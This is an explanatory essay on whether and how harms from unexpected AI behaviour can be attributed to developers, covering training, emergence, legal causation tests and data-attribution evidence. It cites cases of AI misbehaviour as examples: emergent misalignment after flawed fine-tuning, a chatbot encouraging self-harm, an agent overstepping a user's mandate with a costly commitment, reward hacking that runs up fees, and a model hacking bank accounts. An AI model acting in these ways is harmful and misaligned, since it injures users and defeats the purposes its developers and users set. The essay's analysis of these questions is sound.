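# Which unexpected AI model behaviours can be attributed to their developers

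## What is being attributed, and what has to be decided

Attribution is the judgment that a consequence counts as a person's doing for the purposes of responsibility. Courts make this judgment when they decide who pays for an injury, and people make it when they decide whom to blame. It is difficult with AI models because training sometimes gives a model harmful abilities or tendencies that nobody designed. The developer, meaning the organisation that trained and released the model, plainly contributed to the result. Whether the result also counts as the developer's doing is a separate question, which lawyers asked about explosives long before it came up for software.

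### How a model is trained

A conventional program follows instructions that a programmer wrote, but a general-purpose AI model has no such instructions for most of what it does. It is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the basic training loop, in which the network processes an example and, where the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next attempt is better.

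In pretraining, the first stage, the network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model at this stage learns only to predict the next word. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) lists abilities that many people were surprised to see result from this training: grammar, computer code, writing in any style, and recall of facts. Fine-tuning then trains the network further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's outputs, and the algorithm reinforces those that score well. The scores may come from human judgments or, in mathematics and coding, from an automatic check of the answer.

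So the developer never writes the abilities in. In *Risiken digitaler Systeme*, a guide to the technology, the German jurist Zech (2020) calls this training instead of programming, and lists what people still decide. The programmer sets how the system can learn and what limits it must keep to. The trainer chooses the method, the source of the data and when to stop. A claimant can point to each of these decisions as something a person did. Other firms may make further choices, for instance when they run a customer-service chatbot on a model they did not train.

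### Two meanings of "emergent"

Machine-learning researchers took up the word in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. In an example given by Krakauer and colleagues, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights) got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Most of the roughly 100 papers in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) use the word for abilities that appear suddenly in this way. Researchers still disagree about how many of the jumps are real and how many come from the way the test is scored.

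Other researchers call an ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model to have it, however gradually it arrived. Krakauer and colleagues found numerical understanding, analogical reasoning and legal reasoning under this heading. Tendencies can generalise in undesigned ways too. After fine-tuning on narrowly flawed examples, some models misbehave in conversations that have nothing to do with those examples, which researchers call emergent misalignment. (Krakauer and colleagues would reserve "emergence" for something else again, a reorganisation inside the network that permits a simpler description of it. Nothing in the legal question turns on that.)

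Legal writers often treat the two meanings of "emergent" as one and add a conclusion about foresight. Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, defined emergence in robots as "unpredictably useful behavior". Jack Balkin's reply, *The Path of Robotics Law*, called robots' behaviour emergent because their actions may not be predictable. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) says that "emergent actions" make a manufacturer's foresight "tenuous".

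If "emergent" means unpredictable, harm from emergent behaviour is unforeseeable by definition, and a defendant only has to show that the behaviour was emergent. Neither technical meaning of the word supports this. Wei and colleagues ruled out only one method of prediction, "simply extrapolating the performance improvements on smaller-scale models". *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects even to that definition, because it "creates the false impression that only unpredictable abilities are emergent". Undesigned generalisation, the other meaning, can also be foreseeable, since a developer who has seen it in one model has a reason to look for it in the next.

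Keeping prediction out of the definitions is safer. An emergent capability is something a model can do that nobody designed into it and that appears during training or as models get larger. An emergent behaviour is something a model tends to do that its developer neither designed nor asked for. Whether anyone could have expected either one is a matter of evidence, which comes mainly from smaller models for a sudden jump in ability, and from the training data and trial use for an undesigned tendency.

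### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Researchers who measure tendencies call them propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but biased by gender or age. It can find the best allocation but regularly fails to. More capability generally helps, whereas a propensity can do damage by being too strong or too weak. One of the paper's test questions offers $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance, or $500 with a 1% chance. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A system that is too reckless or too timid will choose one of the others, even if it is good at arithmetic.

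Capability and propensity can also vary independently across models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if someone gave them dangerous tools, found that general capability had little to do with how safely a model behaved under pressure. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, makes the same distinction, treating two models as similar only if both their capabilities and their propensities are similar.

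The difference changes what a claimant has to explain. If a criminal uses a model to write malware, the harm required both the model's capability and a person who chose to misuse it, and the developer will point to that person. A companion chatbot, by contrast, might drift over long conversations with a vulnerable user into encouraging self-harm, though no one instructed it to. Yao (2026) bases this scenario in *Acting with AI* on lawsuits against the company Character Technologies. Any fluent model can produce such sentences, but this one did so unasked, so the claimant has to explain where that tendency came from.

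### From cause to attribution

A factual cause is a condition that contributed to the harm. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened but for the conduct. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) compared legal systems in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* and found that liability in all of them requires a causal link and further conditions.

The chatbot's user would never have read those messages without the developer's training run. The same is true of the firm that made the chips, the strangers whose writing ended up in the training data, and a friend who recommended the app. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Calo recalls a 1954 Washington court decision about farmed mink that ate their young in reaction to vibrations from nearby blasting. The blasting company did not have to pay, even though its explosives caused the loss. It would have had to pay if the vibrations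 had brought down a parking garage.

Attribution also differs from several related judgments. Fault concerns whether the developer took less care than it should have, and a careless developer may cause no harm. A product defect is a shortcoming in the thing sold. Under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, a claimant can win against a manufacturer who took every reasonable precaution. Lawyers in the German tradition also distinguish wrongfulness, an objective breach of what the law requires, from fault, which concerns whether the person deserves blame for the breach. Moral blame is separate from the duty to pay compensation, and either can exist without the other. Attribution starts with a harm and a wrong or dangerous product that have already been identified, and requires a decision about whether to assign the harm to that wrong or product.

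German private law uses two tests to narrow the range of causes. Under the adequacy test, a factual cause counts only if it appreciably raised the objective possibility of the kind of harm that occurred. Under the protected-purpose test, a wrongdoer is liable only for the kinds of harm that the violated rule exists to prevent. Lawyers developed the first test to exclude freak sequences of events. They needed the second because a harm can be quite likely yet unrelated to the rule's purpose.

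American courts ask similar questions under the names "proximate cause" and "scope of liability", and mostly consider whether the harm was foreseeable. According to Calo, even under strict liability the claimant must show that the defendant could have foreseen the category of harm. Erdélyi and Erdélyi find the same limit in contract law, where the UN convention on international sales restricts damages to loss that the party in breach foresaw or should have foreseen. The EU's AI Act uses related language, defining systemic risk partly by "reasonably foreseeable negative effects".

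Attribution decides different things in different settings. In a civil suit, it decides who pays compensation. In regulation, a developer can break a rule without hurting anyone, so attribution decides which harms count as results of the breach. Outside the courts, it decides whether blame for the harm is appropriate at all. The EU code requires developers who have signed it to look for the factual causes of a serious incident, but it leaves open who should answer for them. Developers must report the chain of events that "directly or indirectly" led to the incident, and if someone died, they must do so within ten days of learning that their model was involved.

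### The worry about a responsibility gap

If developers are liable only for what they could foresee, they might escape liability for a machine that surprises everyone. Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He argues that people are responsible for what they control, which requires knowing what they are doing and being able to choose otherwise. The user of a machine has that control while it works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. Learning machines upset this division because they change their own rules while in use. In one of his examples, a lift system that learns a building's traffic patterns by trial and error leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an expensive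 meeting. Matthias argues that the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the wait, and so cannot justly be held responsible for it.

The argument proves less than it seems to. Matthias allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the danger. The manufacturer would then be answerable for the decision to sell rather than for one particular wait, and a claim against an AI developer can likewise start from the decision to release a model. The lift also learned in the customer's building, whereas a language model does most of its learning before release, while the developer has it and can test it. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably" and that pre-release test results are an unreliable guide to risk in use.

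Writers on robots and the law had met the problem before Matthias named it. Sam Lehman-Wilzig explored ways to assign accountability for artificial beings in 1981. Calo, who cites him, restated the problem in 2015 as one in which a victim suffers real harm but there is no perpetrator to whom the law can attribute it. Calo's later column gives the best-known kind of example. A self-driving hybrid car has the goal of saving fuel and some freedom to experiment. It learns that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs the engine overnight in the garage, and the carbon monoxide kills the household. The designers had thought of crashes and empty tanks, but not of this. How surprising the behaviour is depends a good deal on how one describes it. Nobody predicts that a car will poison a family in their sleep, but an engineer could be expected to check whether software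 that controls an engine and has a fuel-economy target might run the engine at a bad time or place.

In 2026, the worry concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as web search and email. Yao retells a *New York Times* report about a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. By morning it had agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao thinks proximate cause is hard to apply to such cases, because the developer cannot predict the particular error and the user cannot predict the steps the agent will take. Other scholars reply that this type of failure is foreseeable even when a particular instance is not. Yao accepts that as a reason to think somebody owed a duty of care, but denies that it shows how to divide the fault between developer and user.

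Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, argues that AI systems do not inflict harm by themselves. She describes the harm as "AI-mediated" and the result of human decisions, which are hard to trace because they are spread over many parties. This rebuts the idea that no human caused the harm, but it is weaker against the claim that no human could have foreseen it.

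California's legislature has made nearly the same distinction. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

### The order of the judgment

That argument goes better in a fixed order, because each step relies on what the step before it settled.

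1. Show the cause. Some choice by the developer, about data, rewards, testing or release, must have contributed to the harm. Without that there is nothing to attribute.
2. Fix the description of the behaviour. That a widely used model will at some point state a falsehood about somebody is close to certain. That it will invent one specific crime for one specific person is wildly improbable. Both describe the same event, so anyone who picks the description after looking at the odds can get whatever answer they want.
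3. Test adequacy on the knowledge that counts. Did the developer's choice appreciably raise the possibility of a harm of that description? The answer depends on whose knowledge goes into the estimate, and as of what date.
4. Test protected purpose. Which rule did the developer break, and is this the sort of harm that the rule exists to prevent?

An injured person whose claim fails at any of these steps may get no compensation. Erdélyi and Erdélyi think some learning systems cause harms that no one could foresee in the legal sense, and they propose compensating such victims through guarantee schemes funded at least partly by the AI industry.

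## Showing that a training choice caused the harm

A developer can break a rule without causing the harm that follows. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from the film *Flight*. A pilot drinks and snorts cocaine before take-off, and the plane goes into a dive because the maintenance staff had failed to replace a part. The pilot may deserve to lose his licence, but he did not cause the dive.

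In their survey *Causation*, the legal scholars Wright and Puppe (2016) insist that the wrongful aspect of the defendant's conduct must have caused the injury. If a developer was careless about one dataset, the claimant has to connect the harm to that dataset, not just to the training run as a whole. The three main definitions of this causal connection give the same answer in simple cases but different answers when several things were each enough to cause the harm.

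### The but-for test

To apply the but-for test, we imagine the same situation without the condition but otherwise unchanged, and use known regularities to work out whether the effect would still have followed. If it would not have, the condition was a cause.

It is often unclear what should replace the condition being removed. Wright and Puppe ask how fast a driver who was ten miles an hour over the limit would otherwise have been going, or whether he would have been playing golf instead. Lawyers usually change only the condition at issue and ignore what else would have had to be different. Removing a dataset could mean training on the remaining data or on a substitute, and the two resulting models might behave differently. A failure to act raises a similar question. A claimant who complains that the developer skipped a safety test has to show that the test would have revealed the tendency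 and that the developer would then have acted on it.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a mixture of two datasets, one of programming answers with hidden security holes and the other of bad medical advice. Either dataset alone would have given the model a tendency to offer malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A user asks the model about his savings, follows its advice and loses the money.

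Under the but-for test, neither dataset caused the tendency, because either one alone would have produced it. Lawyers call this overdetermination. In their standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. *The Result and its Causal Explanation in Criminal Law* (Puppe, 1980) gives another example, in which two people each independently put a lethal dose of strychnine in the same drink.

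If the developer was careless about both datasets, the claimant can treat choosing them as a single act, without which the user would have kept his savings. Causation is harder to show when only one choice was wrongful. For example, a supplier may have warned that the medical answers were wrong, while nobody could have spotted the flaws in the code. The developer can then argue that its carelessness made no difference. Or two companies may have trained the model together, each bringing one dataset. Each company can then blame the other's dataset, and the user can recover from neither.

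Some lawyers try to save the test by describing the result in more detail. They argue that the victim's death from two doses of strychnine would not have happened without both. Wright and Puppe object that this is circular, because the two doses belong in the description only if both were causes. The same method would make the victim's hat a cause of death if the description mentioned that he was wearing it. Puppe also gives the example of a switchman who diverts a train from one track to another when a landslide has blocked both. The passengers would have died either way, but under this method he counts as having caused their deaths because they died in a different place.

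German lawyers also have a "formula of alternatives". If the effect would survive the removal of any one of several conditions but not the removal of all of them, each is a cause. The formula correctly counts both datasets as causes. But it also counts irrelevant conditions, such as the carpet in the developer's office, because the tendency would survive the removal of the carpet but not the removal of the carpet and both datasets.

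### The NESS test

Under the NESS test, a condition is a cause if it was "necessary for the sufficiency of a set of existing antecedent conditions" and that set was sufficient for the effect. Wright (1985) named the test in *Causation in Tort Law*, with NESS standing for "necessary element of a sufficient set". H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré had developed the idea from John Stuart Mill, and Puppe had independently reached much the same test.

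In the example, the conditions that really held included the original model, the training method, a long enough run, the flawed code and the bad medical advice. Without the medical advice, the remaining conditions are still enough to produce the tendency. If the code is removed as well, they no longer are. The code was therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, which makes it a cause. The same steps with the datasets swapped show that the medical advice was a cause too. Showing that the code was a cause doesn't require imagining a world in which the developer never used the medical data, because the explanation doesn't rely on that data.

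The office carpet does not count as a cause, because any set of conditions that is sufficient with the carpet is also sufficient without it. Nor does a third flawed dataset that the developer bought but never used because it stopped the training run early. A set that includes this dataset is sufficient only if the model trained on it, which never happened. Wright and Puppe apply the same reasoning to a fire that arrives after the house has burned down.

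Causation is harder to show when the tendency depends on the number of flawed examples. Suppose it appears once a model has seen 8,000 of them, and three suppliers provide 4,000 each. No single supplier's data was necessary or sufficient. Each is still a cause under NESS, because its data forms a sufficient set with that of one other supplier. Wright and Puppe give the example of three votes in favour of a measure that needed two.

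Wright and Puppe disagree about a different mixture, in which one supplier provides 8,000 flawed examples and another provides 4,000. Wright counts the smaller contribution as a cause. He describes the larger one as "at least 4,000", which is true, and under that description the smaller one is necessary to reach the threshold. Puppe refuses to describe it that way because the larger contribution was sufficient by itself. Developers mix data from many sources of very different sizes, so whether a minor source counts as a cause could depend on which view is accepted. Wright would let courts excuse a trivial contributor, but on grounds of responsibility rather than causation.

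Wright (2021) reports in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* that academics generally accept NESS, as do a growing number of the courts that know of it.

### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined causes by means of structural equations. Each relevant fact becomes a variable, and an equation for each variable gives its value in terms of the others. Let C be 1 if the developer used the flawed code and 0 if not, let M be the same for the medical advice, and let T be 1 if the model has the harmful tendency. Where either dataset is enough, the equation is

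T = max(C, M)

so T is 1 if at least one of C and M is 1. An equation of this kind works in one direction only. Changing C can change T, but removing the tendency by some other means would not change which data the developer had used. To find out what would have happened, overwrite the value of a variable and recalculate the ones that depend on it.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the current version. A setting of one or more variables, X = x, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

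1. X = x and the outcome both really happened.
2. There is some other setting x′, and some set of variables W (which may be empty), such that changing X to x′ while holding W at its actual values makes the outcome false.
3. X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The second condition is a but-for test in which we may hold other facts at their actual values. If we change C, the variable for the code dataset, to 0, T is still 1, whether or not we hold M at its actual value of 1. So C = 1 is not a cause, and neither is M = 1. If we change both C and M to 0, T is 0, and since neither change was enough by itself, the pair is minimal. The cause is therefore "C = 1 and M = 1", and Halpern calls each dataset part of a cause.

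That corrects the but-for result, though differently from NESS, which counts each dataset as a cause in its own right. Earlier versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition agreed with NESS here, because they allowed M to be set to 0 even though its actual value was 1. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause under his definition. He also admits that he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and that the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

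*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) applies this definition to the recorded commands of AI agents that control machines, because methods that look for a single culprit misdescribe overdetermined accidents. It proves that its results match those of NESS if the incident is monotone, which roughly means that adding a harmful command never averts the harm. Training data may not meet this condition, since one dataset can dilute or counteract another.

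### When both datasets are needed, and when one is in reserve

Suppose instead that neither dataset alone would have produced the tendency, but the mixture did. The equation becomes T = min(C, M), so T is 1 only if both C and M are 1. Or suppose that either dataset alone was enough, and the developer used only the code but would have bought the medical advice if the code had been unavailable. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) discusses a case with the same structure as this second example, in which a trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve.

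| | Either dataset enough | Neither enough alone | Only the code used, medical advice in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | neither is a cause | each is a cause | the code is not a cause |
| NESS | each is a cause | each is a cause | the code is a cause |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | each is part of a cause | each is a cause | the code is a cause |

When the model needed both datasets to develop the tendency, withholding either one would have prevented it. Each company's contribution is therefore a cause under all three definitions, and the two companies that trained the model together can no longer escape blame by pointing to each other.

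In the reserve case, the developer argues that every other developer's data was just as bad. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, this argument fails because the reserve dataset was never used. If we hold that fact fixed and change C to 0, the tendency disappears. Wright and Puppe accept that a court may still reduce or refuse compensation if the victim would have been just as badly off anyway, but they treat this as a limit on responsibility, which they say lawyers often mistake for a test of causation.

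### What would count as evidence

The equations suggest an experiment with four models: one trained on neither dataset, one on the code alone, one on the medical advice alone, and one on both. The tendency will appear in every model but the first if either dataset alone is enough to cause it, and only in the last model if both are needed.

As a shortcut, many experimenters remove one thing at a time from the full training mixture. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines an example's influence in the usual way, as the value of some measurement on the full model minus its value after retraining without that example. This is a numerical version of the but-for test, and it fails in the same case. If either of two datasets alone would have caused the harm, each would have an influence of zero, and a careless reader would conclude that neither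 mattered.

Small retraining experiments can show that particular training examples contributed to a model's errors. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes one with errors planted in the training data, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy". Researchers ranked the examples by estimated influence, removed the top ten for each subject and retrained the model, which then repeated the errors less often. Any such experiment needs a control, because removing any examples leaves the model less data to learn from. In *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), researchers retrained image generators repeatedly, sometimes without the highest-scoring images and sometimes without an equal number of random ones. The random removals show how much of the change comes from having less data.

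Retraining large models is usually too expensive, so researchers estimate influence mathematically from the finished model. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught the model each fact. When a single document taught a fact, a method called TRAK found it about 90% of the time. When fifty differently worded documents taught the same fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. The rate for another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

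Redundant sources are therefore a practical as well as a philosophical problem, though not a hopeless one. Yu and colleagues found that the usual methods average over every word of a document, which obscures the few that matter. Scoring only the most informative words, with a different measure of error, recovered between 35 and 72 percentage points. Plain keyword search also did well, because each invented fact had distinctive words. A tendency to give malicious advice has no such keyword, so the result may not carry over.

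Developers can also gather evidence with less computation by comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. If the tendency is absent from one checkpoint and present in the next, the training between them probably supplied the last condition it needed, but data from much earlier may have been just as necessary. In the two-dataset example, checkpoints would reveal little if the developer had mixed the datasets from the start.

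Reinforcement learning makes causation even harder to show, because the model's own outputs become material for its later training. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that changing one item then changes the data that comes after it. Replaying the old outputs with one score altered leaves out this effect, so it would not test whether a badly chosen reward caused the tendency. The experimenter has to let the model generate new outputs after the change.

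Even a full retraining experiment needs repeating, because training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. If the original model misbehaves and a single retrained one does not, the difference may be due to the missing dataset or to chance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore compare the distribution of results from many runs with the data against that from many runs without it. Comparing only the averages can mislead. In one of their small demonstrations, removing a particular example barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary far more between runs. Similarly, a dataset could make a very badly behaved model more likely without making behaviour worse on average.

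All of this is evidence about what a dataset tends to do, but a court has to decide what it did in one model. *GUDA* (2026), which measures the influence of groups of training images, describes its comparison as an operational one between models, not a causal statement about a single case. The court also has to decide whether the training data caused the answer in a particular conversation. Suppose the model gives malicious financial advice in 20 of every 1,000 conversations, and models trained without either dataset do so in 1 of every 1,000. If the datasets never prevented a bad answer, about 19 of every 20 bad answers are due to them, but the user's could be the one that would have occurred anyway. Wright and Puppe argue that courts should require, and usually do require, a belief about the case itself rather than a statistic alone. A record of the conversation might help, for example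 if the advice closely resembled other answers that appear only after training on the flawed data.

The developer has most of this evidence, along with the computers that could produce more. A developer can also plan ahead to make the question easier to answer. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) sets out conditions under which one source can be removed exactly, without retraining, from an image generator built from separately trained parts. For ordinary models, the outcome may depend largely on who has to prove what. Wright and Puppe cite an account of German law in which a claimant only has to show that the defendant's conduct as a whole caused the injury, and the defendant then has to prove that the wrongful aspect did not. Where proof is generally impossible, some courts presume causation or award damages in proportion to its probability.

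### Choosing the variables to suit the answer

Whether something counts as a cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition depends on which variables are in the causal model, and usually more than one choice is defensible. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have been enough to start. Choosing different variables can likewise change whether the datasets count as causes.

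We can add a variable S, for "the medical advice produced the tendency by itself". S is 1 if M is 1 and C is 0, and T = max(C, S). The developer actually used both datasets, so S is 0. If we hold S at 0 and change C to 0, T becomes 0, so the code is a cause by itself. Changing M makes no difference to T, whichever other variables we hold fixed, so the medical advice is no longer even part of a cause. Beckers's formal version of NESS gives the same result with these equations.

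The new equations predict the same results as T = max(C, M) for all four combinations of data, so the four-model experiment cannot distinguish them. Yet under the new equations, the company that supplied the medical advice no longer counts as a contributor. The other company can clear itself in the same way by adding the mirror-image variable. Halpern regards this sensitivity to the choice of variables as a merit, since the choice shows what the person asking cares about. That is reasonable for someone who wants an explanation, but in a lawsuit each side has a reason to choose the variables that help it win.

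Leaving variables out can be just as effective. In the reserve case, omitting the variable for the substitute dataset makes T equal 1 whatever the value of C, so the code is no longer a cause under either NESS or Halpern-Pearl. A claimant can get the opposite result by treating the whole training run as a single variable, which makes the developer a but-for cause of everything the model does.

The best protection is to settle on the variables before anyone works out the verdict, and to treat the two datasets alike. A variable for a hidden mechanism, such as S, should also correspond to something an expert could look for inside the network. If nobody can measure it separately, its only effect is to change the verdict.

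### How little the definitions exclude

Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all versions of his definition, and Beckers proves the same for his version of NESS. Repairing the but-for test therefore only adds causes to a list that was already long. The tendency might not have appeared if the developer had chosen a smaller model, stopped training a week earlier, or rewarded cautious answers more highly. The user would have kept his savings if the developer had not released the model. Each of these choices is a factual cause of his loss, even if it was sensible.

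Mill thought there was no philosophical basis for singling out one condition as the cause. Puppe narrows the set of conditions slightly by asking only what explains the change for the worse. The existence of the victim and the culprit is then part of the starting point, so the culprit's grandmother is not a cause of his crimes. But this test does not exclude any of the developer's choices. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that structural equations alone were not enough to identify causes and added a ranking of how normal different situations are.

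None of the three definitions, in its basic form, refers to what anyone knew or could have expected. If T = max(C, M) is the right equation, it is right whether the medical dataset came with a warning from its supplier or no expert would have suspected it.

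## Choosing how broadly to describe the behaviour

Suppose a developer wants its model to check facts, so during reinforcement learning it gives extra reward for every look-up. Nobody at the company checks whether the look-ups are useful, and the model learns to make them even when it doesn't need the answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the developer meant the score to measure. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so that it can collect it again. A small accounting firm later runs the developer's model as an agent. One night the agent requests the same company record 9,000 times from a registry that charges £2 a request, and the firm has to pay £18,000.

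The model's behaviour can be accurately described as doing something harmful, as gaming its training measure, or as requesting one company record 9,000 times. Nobody could have foreseen those particular requests, although anyone could have foreseen some harm, so a judge often decides the case by choosing a description, before applying any legal test.

The invented figures below give the chance of each event during the model's first year on sale, with the careless reward and with one that gave points only for useful look-ups.

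| Description | Careless reward | Better reward | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model costs some customer money | 99% | 98% | 1.01 |
| The model games a training measure and costs a customer money | 30% | 6% | 5 |
| The model requests one company record 9,000 times in a night | 0.05% | 0.001% | 50 |

On the broadest description, the loss was almost certain and so easy to foresee, but the developer can argue that its carelessness hardly mattered because some customer would very probably have lost money anyway. On the narrowest description, the event had a 1 in 2,000 chance, which few people would plan for, yet the careless reward made it fifty times as likely. A broad description therefore helps the claimant if the legal test is how likely the harm was, but it can hurt the claimant if the test is how far the conduct raised the possibility of harm, as it is under the adequacy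 test.

Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency, and nothing in the event determines which one to use. A 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons has one life expectancy as a smoker and another as a runner. In the accounting firm's case, someone has to decide which outcomes to group together and which models to treat as comparable. The base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs across comparable cases, will probably be higher for models that earned points for look-ups than for language models in general.

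### How courts have fixed the level

Three decisions by judges in London in the early 1960s show how much room there is to choose a broader or narrower description. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operator could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water, although anyone could have foreseen that it would foul the slipways. The Privy Council, then a court of final appeal for Australia, held that the operator was liable only for the kind of damage it could have foreseen, and that fire was a different kind from fouling.

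In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in. A lamp fell down the hole, the paraffin vapour exploded, and one boy was severely burned. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords still held the Post Office liable, because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable and the explosion was only an unusual way of causing them.

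A year later, in *Doughty v Turner*, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result. A worker had knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. The cover caused no harmful splash, but a minute or two later a chemical reaction unknown at the time made the liquid erupt and burn a man standing nearby. The court accepted that a splash was foreseeable but refused to treat the eruption as a variant of one, so the man lost his claim.

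Both victims were burned by something everyone knew could cause burns. The description "burned by the hot liquid" would have covered the eruption, just as "burned by a lamp" covered the explosion. The judges in *Doughty* had a reason to choose "splash", since the chemistry was unknown, but the lamp's explosion had also been a surprise.

American law students learn the point from *United Novelty v Daniels* (1949), a Mississippi case that Rane (2024) retells for computer scientists in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*. A young man was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a room with a lighted gas heater. A rat ran out of the machine with gasoline in its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back, and the machine exploded, killing him. The employer was liable, according to Rane, because an explosion was a foreseeable result of using gasoline that way, even if a burning rat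 was not. *The Flaming Rat Case*, a lawyer's post on the blog Abnormal Use, doubts that the rat mattered. Anyone who saw it would almost certainly have died in the explosion, and the court itself called the rat inconsequential. On this reading, the employer lost because it had a duty to warn its workers about gasoline near open flames and enforce the warning, and there was no evidence it had done either.

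American law has no firmer rule for choosing how broadly to describe the behaviour. Lior (2024) points out in *Holding AI Accountable* that the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of that law, leaves the choice to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts.

### What writers on AI liability propose

Lior thinks misuse and plain malfunctions cause little difficulty. The hard cases are alignment failures, in which a system pursues goals other than those people gave it. Such failures are foreseeable in general but rarely in detail, so liability depends on how broadly the failure is described. She argues for a broad description, because AI companies know about the problem and sell their systems anyway. She warns that a narrow description could let them use the alignment problem to escape liability altogether.

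Herbosch also favours a broad description. He argues that negligence law requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, and that for today's systems it generally is. He first makes this argument about people who deploy AI systems, then repeats it for causation in general. His premise is that current systems perform specific tasks, so their errors lead to familiar harms such as a wrong analysis or a car crash. He concedes that "strong" AI, with the general intelligence of a person, might behave in ways that make even the category of harm unpredictable.

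That premise fits a scan reader or a self-driving car better than a general-purpose model, which might both write software and comfort a lonely teenager. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls such models "polymathic". Long before a model matches human intelligence, there are too many things it might do for us to define the categories by its tasks.

Weil, a law professor who wants AI companies to face much wider liability, takes a similar approach to punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), he says the jury should ask what risk the people who trained and deployed the system should have seen. Those people did not know it would fail in this particular way, so he says jurors shouldn't read too much into the details, though they may learn something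 from the failure about what the company knew or should have known.

Other lawyers expect less agreement. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a user who tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts. They think this possibility was "at least arguably" foreseeable to the developer, even though neither the developer nor the user predicted it. They call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept" and note that judges sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because liability for it seems unfair. They expect American states to differ, as those states have over gun makers' liability for mass shootings, although that prediction is mainly about criminals who misuse a model.

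Defendants will stress the novel way in which the harm came about. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) traces the unpredictability of AI to developers' own design choices, and expects developers to plead that they could not have imagined the outcome. That plea has not always ended a case early. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her son's suicide after he had become dependent on a role-playing chatbot. According to Fathom, an AI policy organisation, the court let her negligence claim proceed on the allegation that the developers knew of the product's inherent risks. That is a broad description, but she still had to prove her claim.

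### What goes wrong at each extreme

Any harm is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough. Lior cites a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips mines the whole earth for material, and infers that catastrophic harm from AI is foreseeable. If such a general warning were enough, every injury caused by an AI system would have been foreseeable from the day the warning appeared. By the same reasoning, the blasting company would have had to pay for the mink that ate their young, since anyone can foresee that explosions will damage a neighbour's property.

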